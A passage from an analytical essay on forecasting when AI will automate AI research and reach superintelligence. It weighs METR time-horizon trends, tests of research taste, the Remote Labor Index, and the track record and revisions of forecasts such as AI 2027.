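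The trends within Anthropic's models are also inconsistent. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, the smaller Opus models have been gaining about 35 points a year and the larger Mythos models 27 to 29. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one has to change. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's output.

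A few scores are enough to estimate how capable models are, but they are much less reliable for estimating whether progress is speeding up. If three scores, taken six months apart, rise by 11 points and then by 14.5, the pace appears to have risen from 22 points a year to 29. But if each score has a standard error of 2 points, that increase of 7 points a year has a standard error of about 10, so the pace may not have increased at all. Including more models reduces the error, but estimating acceleration always magnifies the noise in the scores.

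This affects some methods more than others. Extending research taste in a straight line requires only an estimate of the present pace. The uplift-per-point method and the filtered model also depend on how fast the pace is changing, which is much harder to estimate from the data. July or September 2027 is therefore better supported than February, though it still depends on METR being right about the doubling.

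Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) raises a different problem. Forecasters mostly extend trends in what is easy to measure, but those trends don't directly show how close AI is to doing AI research, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. METR's index has this weakness because its benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. Anthropic's automation chart is a more direct measure, but one company produced it and outsiders can't check how it classified the tasks.

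Still, a forecast based only on the long-run average will be too late if AI has begun to speed up its own development, because the older data describe a process that no longer exists. With only a few noisy data points, it is sensible to give each explanation some probability. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that AI's contribution is as large as Lifland and colleagues believe, and a 75% chance that a SAR would then arrive by the end of 2027. If the contribution is smaller, the chance of a SAR by that date might be 15%. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 39%. This is close to Mowshowitz's figure, even though the forecaster thinks METR's estimate is more likely than not too high.

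## Does success on easily checked tasks make late dates unlikely?

A forecaster who gives a 39% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 still has 61% to spread over later years. How much of that should go to the late 2030s and beyond depends partly on how far AI can get towards superintelligence through easily checked work. If such work is enough, AI that already excels at it could get there within a few years. If AI also has to make decisions that nobody can score quickly, we can infer much less about the date from its success in programming and mathematics.

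### How much of AI research is easy to check?

In his April essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt concludes that little of AI companies' current research is easy to check. Most of it needs either an expensive experiment to show whether an idea works, or good taste to find the idea, set up the experiment and interpret the result. The table is based on his examples.

| Work | Easy to check? | Why |
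|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code for a precisely specified experiment | Yes | The AI can compare its code with a slow version that is known to be correct |
| Building internal tools with a clear specification | Yes | Ordinary tests show whether they work |
| Improving prompts and agent software | Often | A cheap benchmark can score each change |
| Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Unclear | A flawed task can look fine, and it isn't clear how much harm flawed tasks do |
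| Optimising a full-scale training run | No | Only costly experiments show whether a change is correct and efficient |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | No | Both depend on taste |

Greenblatt would expect AI that mastered only easily checked work to speed up research moderately before something else limited progress. But companies may find ways to rely more on easily checked work. For example, some complicated model designs are too laborious to program and optimise, and AI that did this reliably would make them practical.

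He also thinks much of today's progress comes from fairly unoriginal research. AI with somewhat better taste than it had in the spring could do months of work on such a research project by itself if people supplied the ideas. As an extreme case, he imagines AI that does easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than current AI at anything else. He expects AI research would then accelerate enormously, perhaps through vast numbers of small experiments.

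To get more out of large experiments than the best researchers do, however, AI would need research taste at least as good as theirs. In April, Greenblatt thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

### Greenblatt's revised odds

Even so, he nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He gave four reasons. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations several times in a row. He had seen AI make months or years of progress on huge, easily checked projects. He expected companies to do much larger training runs in 2026. And better agent software, which instructs and coordinates several copies of a model, had improved results on very large tasks more than he expected.

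The huge projects matter most for judging late dates. Greenblatt had considered them hard, so AI's success on them raised his opinion of its general ability and of what reinforcement learning can achieve. The doubling of AI's time horizon on such tasks also seemed to be speeding up earlier than he had expected. AI this good at easily checked work might also speed up AI research directly, although he was unsure by how much.

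His caution comes mostly from watching AI do research. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, AI could do straightforward tasks that would take a person a day to a few weeks, but it often made bad choices or rated bad results as good. He partly made up for this by having it do a lot of extra, low-value work. He also expected growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years.

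The revised odds still leave most of the probability after 2028. Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for the point at which the leading company would rather lose all its AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median for a similar point covering mining, manufacturing, energy and war was late 2034. He called these guesses unstable, and over the previous week he had moved them to later dates.

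### What a change of mind does to the long tail

An invented example shows how such a revision changes a whole distribution. Suppose that if easily checked work is enough, the wait for superintelligence has a median of 1.5 years, and if it isn't, the median is 14 years. Suppose also that both waits are exponential, meaning that the chance of still waiting halves every 1.5 years in the fast case and every 14 years in the slow case. If p is the probability that easily checked work is enough, the chance of waiting more than t years is:

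p × 2^(−t/1.5) + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/14)

| Probability that easily checked work is enough | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 10 years | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 7 years | 43% | 26% |
| 60% | about 3 years | 25% | 15% |
| 90% | under 2 years | 7% | 4% |

Raising p from 30% to 60% more than halves the median, but the chance of waiting over ten years falls only from 43% to 25%. Nearly all of that 25% comes from the slow case. To bring the chance of waiting over ten years below 10%, a forecaster has to be about 85% sure that easily checked work is enough. A forecast can therefore give substantial probability to both very early and late dates. With p at 60%, there is a 24% chance of superintelligence within one year and a 25% chance that it takes more than ten.

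If three years pass without superintelligence, a forecaster who began at 60% should also go back to 30%, because in the fast case it would probably have arrived by then.

To move from 30% to 60%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 3.5 times as likely in the fast case as in the slow one. Success on easily checked tasks is rarely that strong, because we should expect a lot of it in both cases. Suppose the mathematics results of autumn 2026 had a 60% chance of happening in the fast case and a 45% chance in the slow one. The forecaster should then raise p from 30% to only 36%. The forecaster can learn more from whether AI's skill carries over to work that is hard to check, and whether research aimed at simple measures produces broad ability.

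### Tests of research taste

Research taste is an especially important skill to test because it affects how much progress a company gets from scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes P-Zero Research's test, which uses eight new problems from AI research, such as training a small language model or choosing its data. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one chip.

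Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. P-Zero used the best human attempt on each problem as its baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needed 10, P-Zero counted the model as having twice the expert's taste.

Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste by this measure (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' taste had doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. On small experiments, at least, AI has improved much more than Greenblatt expected in April.

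Jaffe and Sherburn also put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's August settings. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, for example, that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments, although the test doesn't cover choosing problems.

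They did a similar calculation with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI's effect on research productivity was too small for the loop to sustain itself. With the improvement in taste added, the loop sustains itself under most of that model's assumptions, as long as AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and only if experiments took less than about 30% of spending. Whether progress keeps accelerating could therefore depend on a fairly small share of work that only people can do.

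There are good reasons to discount the trend. P-Zero designed its problems to be easy to score, and when it hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its taste and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 40%. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so people might have lost as much. If the loss is real and always about half, AI would reach any given level on the messier problems only about three months later, because taste is doubling every three months. That delay would hardly change the probability of late dates, but a loss that grew as research became less like the test would change it a lot.

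Models' final scores also improved more slowly than the taste measure suggests. Regardless of computing time, their performance relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ if scores level off late in a run, because a model slightly better than the expert can then reach the expert's final score much sooner without ending up far ahead. The slower trend may be the better guide for research that must go beyond what experts have achieved.

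The models also had weaknesses that forecasters should take seriously. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, so they could ignore gains too small to mean anything, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. P-Zero also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and it found no idea with a component missing from the existing literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent much.

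Models do worse when the only standard is human judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Because the test used only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

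Another experiment, in political science, separated the design of a study from the choice of question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading 2026 models usually beat his. The graders still tended to find the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

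Study design has improved quickly in a field far from software, which is encouraging evidence for transfer. The result on questions is harder to interpret, because the human graders didn't consistently agree about which ones were good. AI will struggle to learn a standard that experts don't share. But if experts can't agree on what makes a good question, people may also have less of an advantage in choosing questions than they believe.

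AI companies still leave these choices to people. In September, OpenAI announced an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

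Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI could improve itself without first being good at most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, partly because they lack basic abilities to learn. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't work as his video editor. Yet it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as broadly as people do.

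This works only if AI research has good measures of progress. Cindy Wu objected that defining them is most of the work. If a measure is slightly wrong, AI may learn to raise its score without getting better at what people wanted.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for narrow tasks often turn out to work more generally. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

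He makes a similar argument about data. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text. AI researchers can make these improvements without being experts in any other field, so automated AI researchers might be able to make them too.

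This is a good answer to the claim that every field needs its own experts to define progress. The historical examples are less convincing, because we remember the narrow methods that turned out to be general and forget the many that didn't. People also had to notice which methods were worth using elsewhere. An automated company could do part of that work by testing each improvement on measures the AI hadn't optimized for, but it would need more experiments and well-chosen measures.

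Paul Christiano also thinks AI can become extremely capable without much practice in the outside world. He told Patel that people could have very little chance of competing with or controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. Such an AI wouldn't need to practise a job in training if it could learn the job within days of starting.

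### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but full automation may be a harder milestone because it can include physical work.

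They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity. Erdil doubts that AI working with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could improve its own efficiency by many orders of magnitude. He doesn't think the evidence justifies a high probability, and puts it at 10 to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects AI's present limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated AI research.

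AI progress may have sped up mainly on tasks that are easy to check, which is one reason to side with Erdil. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up. Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. P-Zero's results partly answer this concern, because progress in research taste also sped up, but only on problems that are easy to score.

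John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the effects of slow gains in judgment. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that people are amazed by each new model and take it for AGI, but after about a month it starts to seem dumb. A model can write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times as productive, because its weak judgment and poor self-checking still hold the project back. He finds it hard to predict how many more times this cycle of amazement and disappointment will repeat.

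In the same discussion, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said he could imagine AI doing extremely well at everything people turn into a benchmark, yet remaining less useful in the real world. But he thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already improves skills beyond the tasks in training.

Another obstacle is that today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the views of Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student. They argue that an AI must keep correcting itself from experience because the world is far more complex than any AI or simulator. They also consider synthetic data "a big mistake", which contradicts Patel's account of recent progress.

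Even if they are right, the delay could be short. Sutton thinks one of the main difficulties, AI's tendency to forget old skills as it learns new ones, is completely curable, and he and Javed have founded a company to build AI that keeps learning. Automated researchers could work on the same problem. But their solutions may be hard to check, because a test could require watching an AI do a job for months.

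Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. If AI were quickly getting better at every kind of work, we would expect customers to pay for it. But slower revenue growth is only weak evidence for late dates, because revenue also depends on how many chips a company has for serving customers. The evidence would be stronger if companies had spare chips and still couldn't find buyers.

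### Evidence from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test of transfer. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

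If the index follows an S-shaped curve and keeps up this pace, it will reach 90% around September 2027. Two data points are too few for a good forecast, but the rise so far is better evidence that AI's skills carry over than the mathematics results are. Suppose this rise was twice as likely in the fast case of the earlier example as in the slow one. Observing it would then raise p from 36% to 53% and lower the chance of waiting more than ten years from 39% to 29%.

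I wouldn't go much further than that on the index alone.

A freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the client has something to inspect. Such projects mostly lack the hardest parts of research, such as deciding what to work on or cooperating with colleagues for months.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, finds that AI's effects have also been surprisingly modest so far outside programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, and he doubts that massive disruption will reach other professions in 2027 or 2028. Lawyers and architects, for example, use AI, but it doesn't seem close to transforming their work. He compares the problem to one in robotics. The company Figure taught a simulated robot to walk, and the real robot could then walk without adjustments, but this approach works less well for many other tasks.

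However, AI can progress quickly and still have small effects, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project and an AI attempt costs almost nothing. The client pays someone to check the attempt and hires the freelancer if the attempt isn't good enough. The table shows the average cost per project.

| AI success rate | If checking costs $100 | If checking costs $250 |
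|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $588 | $738 |
| 21% | $495 | $645 |
| 41.3% | $394 | $544 |
| 90% | $150 | $300 |

AI starts to save money at a success rate of 20% when its work is cheap to check, but only at 50% when checking is expensive. The best models passed 20% only recently. In a profession whose work is expensive to check, AI could therefore have almost no effect until shortly before it has a large one, so the modest impact Lee describes is weak evidence for late dates. His doubts are more convincing for work such as setting a research strategy, where checking a decision can cost as much as making it. In that case AI saves nothing at any success rate, unless people accept its decisions unchecked.

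## How well have earlier forecasts held up?

Nobody can score a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive until it does or the forecast date passes. For now, the record consists of how forecasters have changed their dates and how well they predicted nearer events. The AI Futures Project is the most useful case because it has published its members' old dates and many of their reasons for changing them.

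### One group's moving dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI (by which he meant something like TED-AI) was around 2070. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and from December 2022 to January 2025 his AGI median was 2027. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because AI had done better on benchmarks than he expected. He also mentions spending a lot of time around people who forecast earlier dates.

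| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Work on the model published with *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, evidence that AI can slow programmers down, a talk with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*, early results from a new model |
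| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, impressive new models |

The new model, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. Most of that change came from rebuilding the model on the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Lifland's own date for coding automation moved only from 2030 to early 2032, because he had never fully trusted the old model. Several newspapers, including The Guardian, exaggerated the delay by comparing the new medians with the old forecast's most likely year.

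The spring 2026 revision was based more on new evidence. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project cited the continued fast doubling of time horizons and the popularity of coding agents. It also gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner. But about six of the roughly 17 months in Kokotajlo's revision came from his decision to require a shorter horizon, which was a judgment rather than a measured result.

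In August the team changed its main measure and fixed two errors, which made its dates slightly earlier. In November it kept the same model but moved the dates much more, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. The November change is the clearest case of new evidence changing the forecast.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. Part of that model extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. In one version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

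titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, here 45 months, whatever AI can do today. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches ten working years in about 37 months. Starting from one second, it gets there in about 42 months. An AI 900 times worse would therefore arrive only five months later, so the choice of curve largely determined the date. titotal also objected that the model allowed no uncertainty about the 10%, that very different curves fitted the same data, and that the model gave implausible results when run on past dates.

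In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500. The most important mistake was a bug in the code for how much AI speeds up research. Fixing it delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. The team also fixed the other problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small changes of its own. Together, these revisions moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team also admitted that it had not checked how well the model fitted past data and that its case for ever-faster doublings was underdeveloped.

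The team kept the faster doublings, though, and said it should have given them more than the original 45% weight. It also defended publishing an imperfect model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some guess about when AGI will arrive anyway, and Lifland thinks a model plus intuition is a better basis for that guess than intuition alone. titotal had declined to offer other dates and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The team agreed, but added that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon.

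titotal was right about the model. Repairs that move a median by 27 months show that nobody should have relied on the original date. But a 30% chance was still enough to support the claim the team cared about most, which was that 2027 was a serious possibility.

If the team's latest forecasts are correct, the faulty model's forecast of August 2027 will be more accurate than the repaired model's November 2029, but only by luck, because one error cancelled another. Modelling errors can also make forecasts too late. The team says that fixing a mistaken input in Davidson's 2023 takeoff model moves its median from about 2040 to about 2030.

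### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* (2025) that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they have since graded the scenario themselves. They compare how quickly various measures rose in the scenario and in reality. If a measure took 12 months to reach some level in the scenario and 16 months in reality, it rose at 75% of the scenario's pace.

In April 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. In August they put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Between the two estimates they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, which may explain part of the rise.

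At 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, an event it predicted for August 2027, 28 months after publication, would happen between November 2027 and August 2028. That range is closer to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the scenario was published than to his median at the end of that year, which was 2030.

The predictions' accuracy varied widely around the average. In the earlier grading, revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level, while AI's uplift to research had reached only 17%. Revenue later exceeded the prediction. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The least accurate numerical prediction was for public attention, which showed no rise in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. They also expected China's government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026,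 but there was no sign of that. The scenario's leading company was well protected against criminal hackers and insiders by then, but the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents.

Naam's verdict, based on real work, is much harsher. At 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. If task lengths double every four months, reality would be more than two years behind the scenario. Part of the gap exists because the scenario's curve describes benchmark tasks, which are easier for AI than real work. Even so, a single grade of 70 to 90% overstates what AI can do inside companies.

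### Forecasts that were too slow

Most other forecasters predicted less progress than *AI 2027* did, and their forecasts have been less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own from the LEAP panel, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
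| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

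Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected AI to have little effect on output or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

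The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

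Todd traces his other errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On a difficult test, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a score of 10% to rise by only another two points will forecast far too low.

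These results are good evidence that the panels underestimated how fast AI would progress, but weaker evidence of how large the error was. Most of them are explained by one surprise, which is that the faster trend continued. Three of the five questions also concern easily checked tasks, where AI has improved most.

Cotra made a similar mistake and corrected it sooner. In January, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

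By November METR's figure was about 40 hours. Her first forecast was too low, and the revised one will probably be too high, although METR has since changed its tasks, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out. A 10% forecast will still have been reasonable if full automation doesn't happen by then.

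### Anthropic's early date

Anthropic made a bolder forecast than any of these. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt proposed a test for Anthropic's prediction. He says powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. In late 2025, he gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

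He also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen first. AI would speed up research engineers 1.8x in March 2026, almost 3x in June and about 5x in September. By September it would also complete most engineering tasks that take a person inside the company many months. Anthropic's employees reported speedups of 4x in the spring and about 12x in October, which would put the company ahead of this schedule. But OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which would put OpenAI far behind it. The task results are more convincing, because employees find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

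Greenblatt's main argument was that METR's trend pointed to time horizons of only 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. AI reached both by May. Progress has been faster than the trend he relied on, but the prediction he criticised may still prove wrong.

If Anthropic's forecast fails, that would be only weak evidence for Greenblatt's view. Suppose Anthropic meant a 50% chance. Failure was then 50% likely on Anthropic's view and 94% likely on Greenblatt's, so it would less than double the odds in favour of Greenblatt's view. Success would multiply the odds in favour of Anthropic's view by about eight.

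### The surprise of November 2026

Some much more recent forecasts can be checked against METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had put the probability of a 1.7x acceleration from AI at under 4%, and Greenblatt had expected at most 1.3x this year. In August 2025, Greenblatt had seen no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster trend to that October. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

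One such surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad. If someone tracks ten unrelated quantities, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will land in a range with a 4% probability. But AI's effect on research drives the model's takeoff, so an error here matters more than most.

The team had also been revising its estimates of AI's contribution downwards. The December 2025 model assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and by August the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when *AI 2027* came out. In the earlier grading, AI's contribution was at 17% of its predicted level. By November, on the team's reading of METR, it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have risen very steeply, but such a large swing in under a year probably also means that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

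Lifland and colleagues consider both wrong inputs and wrong equations, and stress that their analysis is highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to being an Automated Coder. For example, such AI might already help research much more than the model allows.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the model estimated that a milestone was 24 months away at the old pace. If that much progress still remains but AI speeds up research more than the model estimated, the wait at 1.7 times the old pace is about 14 months. If only half that much progress remains, the wait is about seven months. It may also be that AI causes less of the acceleration than METR believes, in which case the August model needs little change.

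### Could the forecasters have seen it coming?

Mowshowitz thinks many people should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying that their research was speeding up. Tadepalli thinks people are now updating too quickly, and finds it suspicious that their updates are so one-sided. Both complaints can be fair. A forecaster may have ignored the companies' statements for too long and then given METR's report too much weight because it was the first outside confirmation.

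One test for predictable revisions is whether a forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who is sure to raise their estimate next month should raise it now. But moves in one direction can be more frequent if they are also smaller. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a milestone by some date, there might be a one in four chance of news that raises this to 50%, and a three in four chance of news that lowers it to 10%. The average is still 20%. Several small moves down followed by one large move up can therefore be sensible.

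Medians don't follow the rule. When a milestone fails to arrive, the median usually gets later because the early dates have dropped out, and this accounts for some of the delay in 2025. A long run of moves to earlier dates is more suspicious. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, there would still have been a one in 16 chance of all five going in the same direction. The run hints that he was updating too slowly. His own explanation supports this, because he said he used to discount early dates in the belief that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

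General opinion on timelines has swung more than the technology has. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes excitement after the first reasoning models, doubt later in 2025 and a return to very short timelines in early 2026, while AI steadily became more useful. Kokotajlo's forecasts were steadier. From November 2020 to August 2026, his medians stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, so most of his revisions were small compared with the uncertainty he acknowledged.

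The team's treatment of its own model is better evidence of overconfidence, because the forecasters drew lessons from a record too short to support any. In August, Kokotajlo narrowed his distribution because three methods agreed, and Lifland was reassured that he had set his date for a superhuman coder later than the old model's. Three months later, both expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, which would make the old model's date more accurate than Lifland's.

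Even a long record of good short-range forecasts would reveal little about how well someone can forecast superintelligence. Forecasting FrontierMath scores and revenue tests whether someone understands current trends, but the length of a takeoff depends on how research progresses once AI does nearly all of it. In the earlier table of software doublings, the first three doublings take about 12 months in the case that speeds up and about 16 months in the case that slows down. Today's measurements are so noisy that forecasters who believed in either case could score equally well for a year. Yet 20 doublings would take 33 months in the first case and 38 years in the second.
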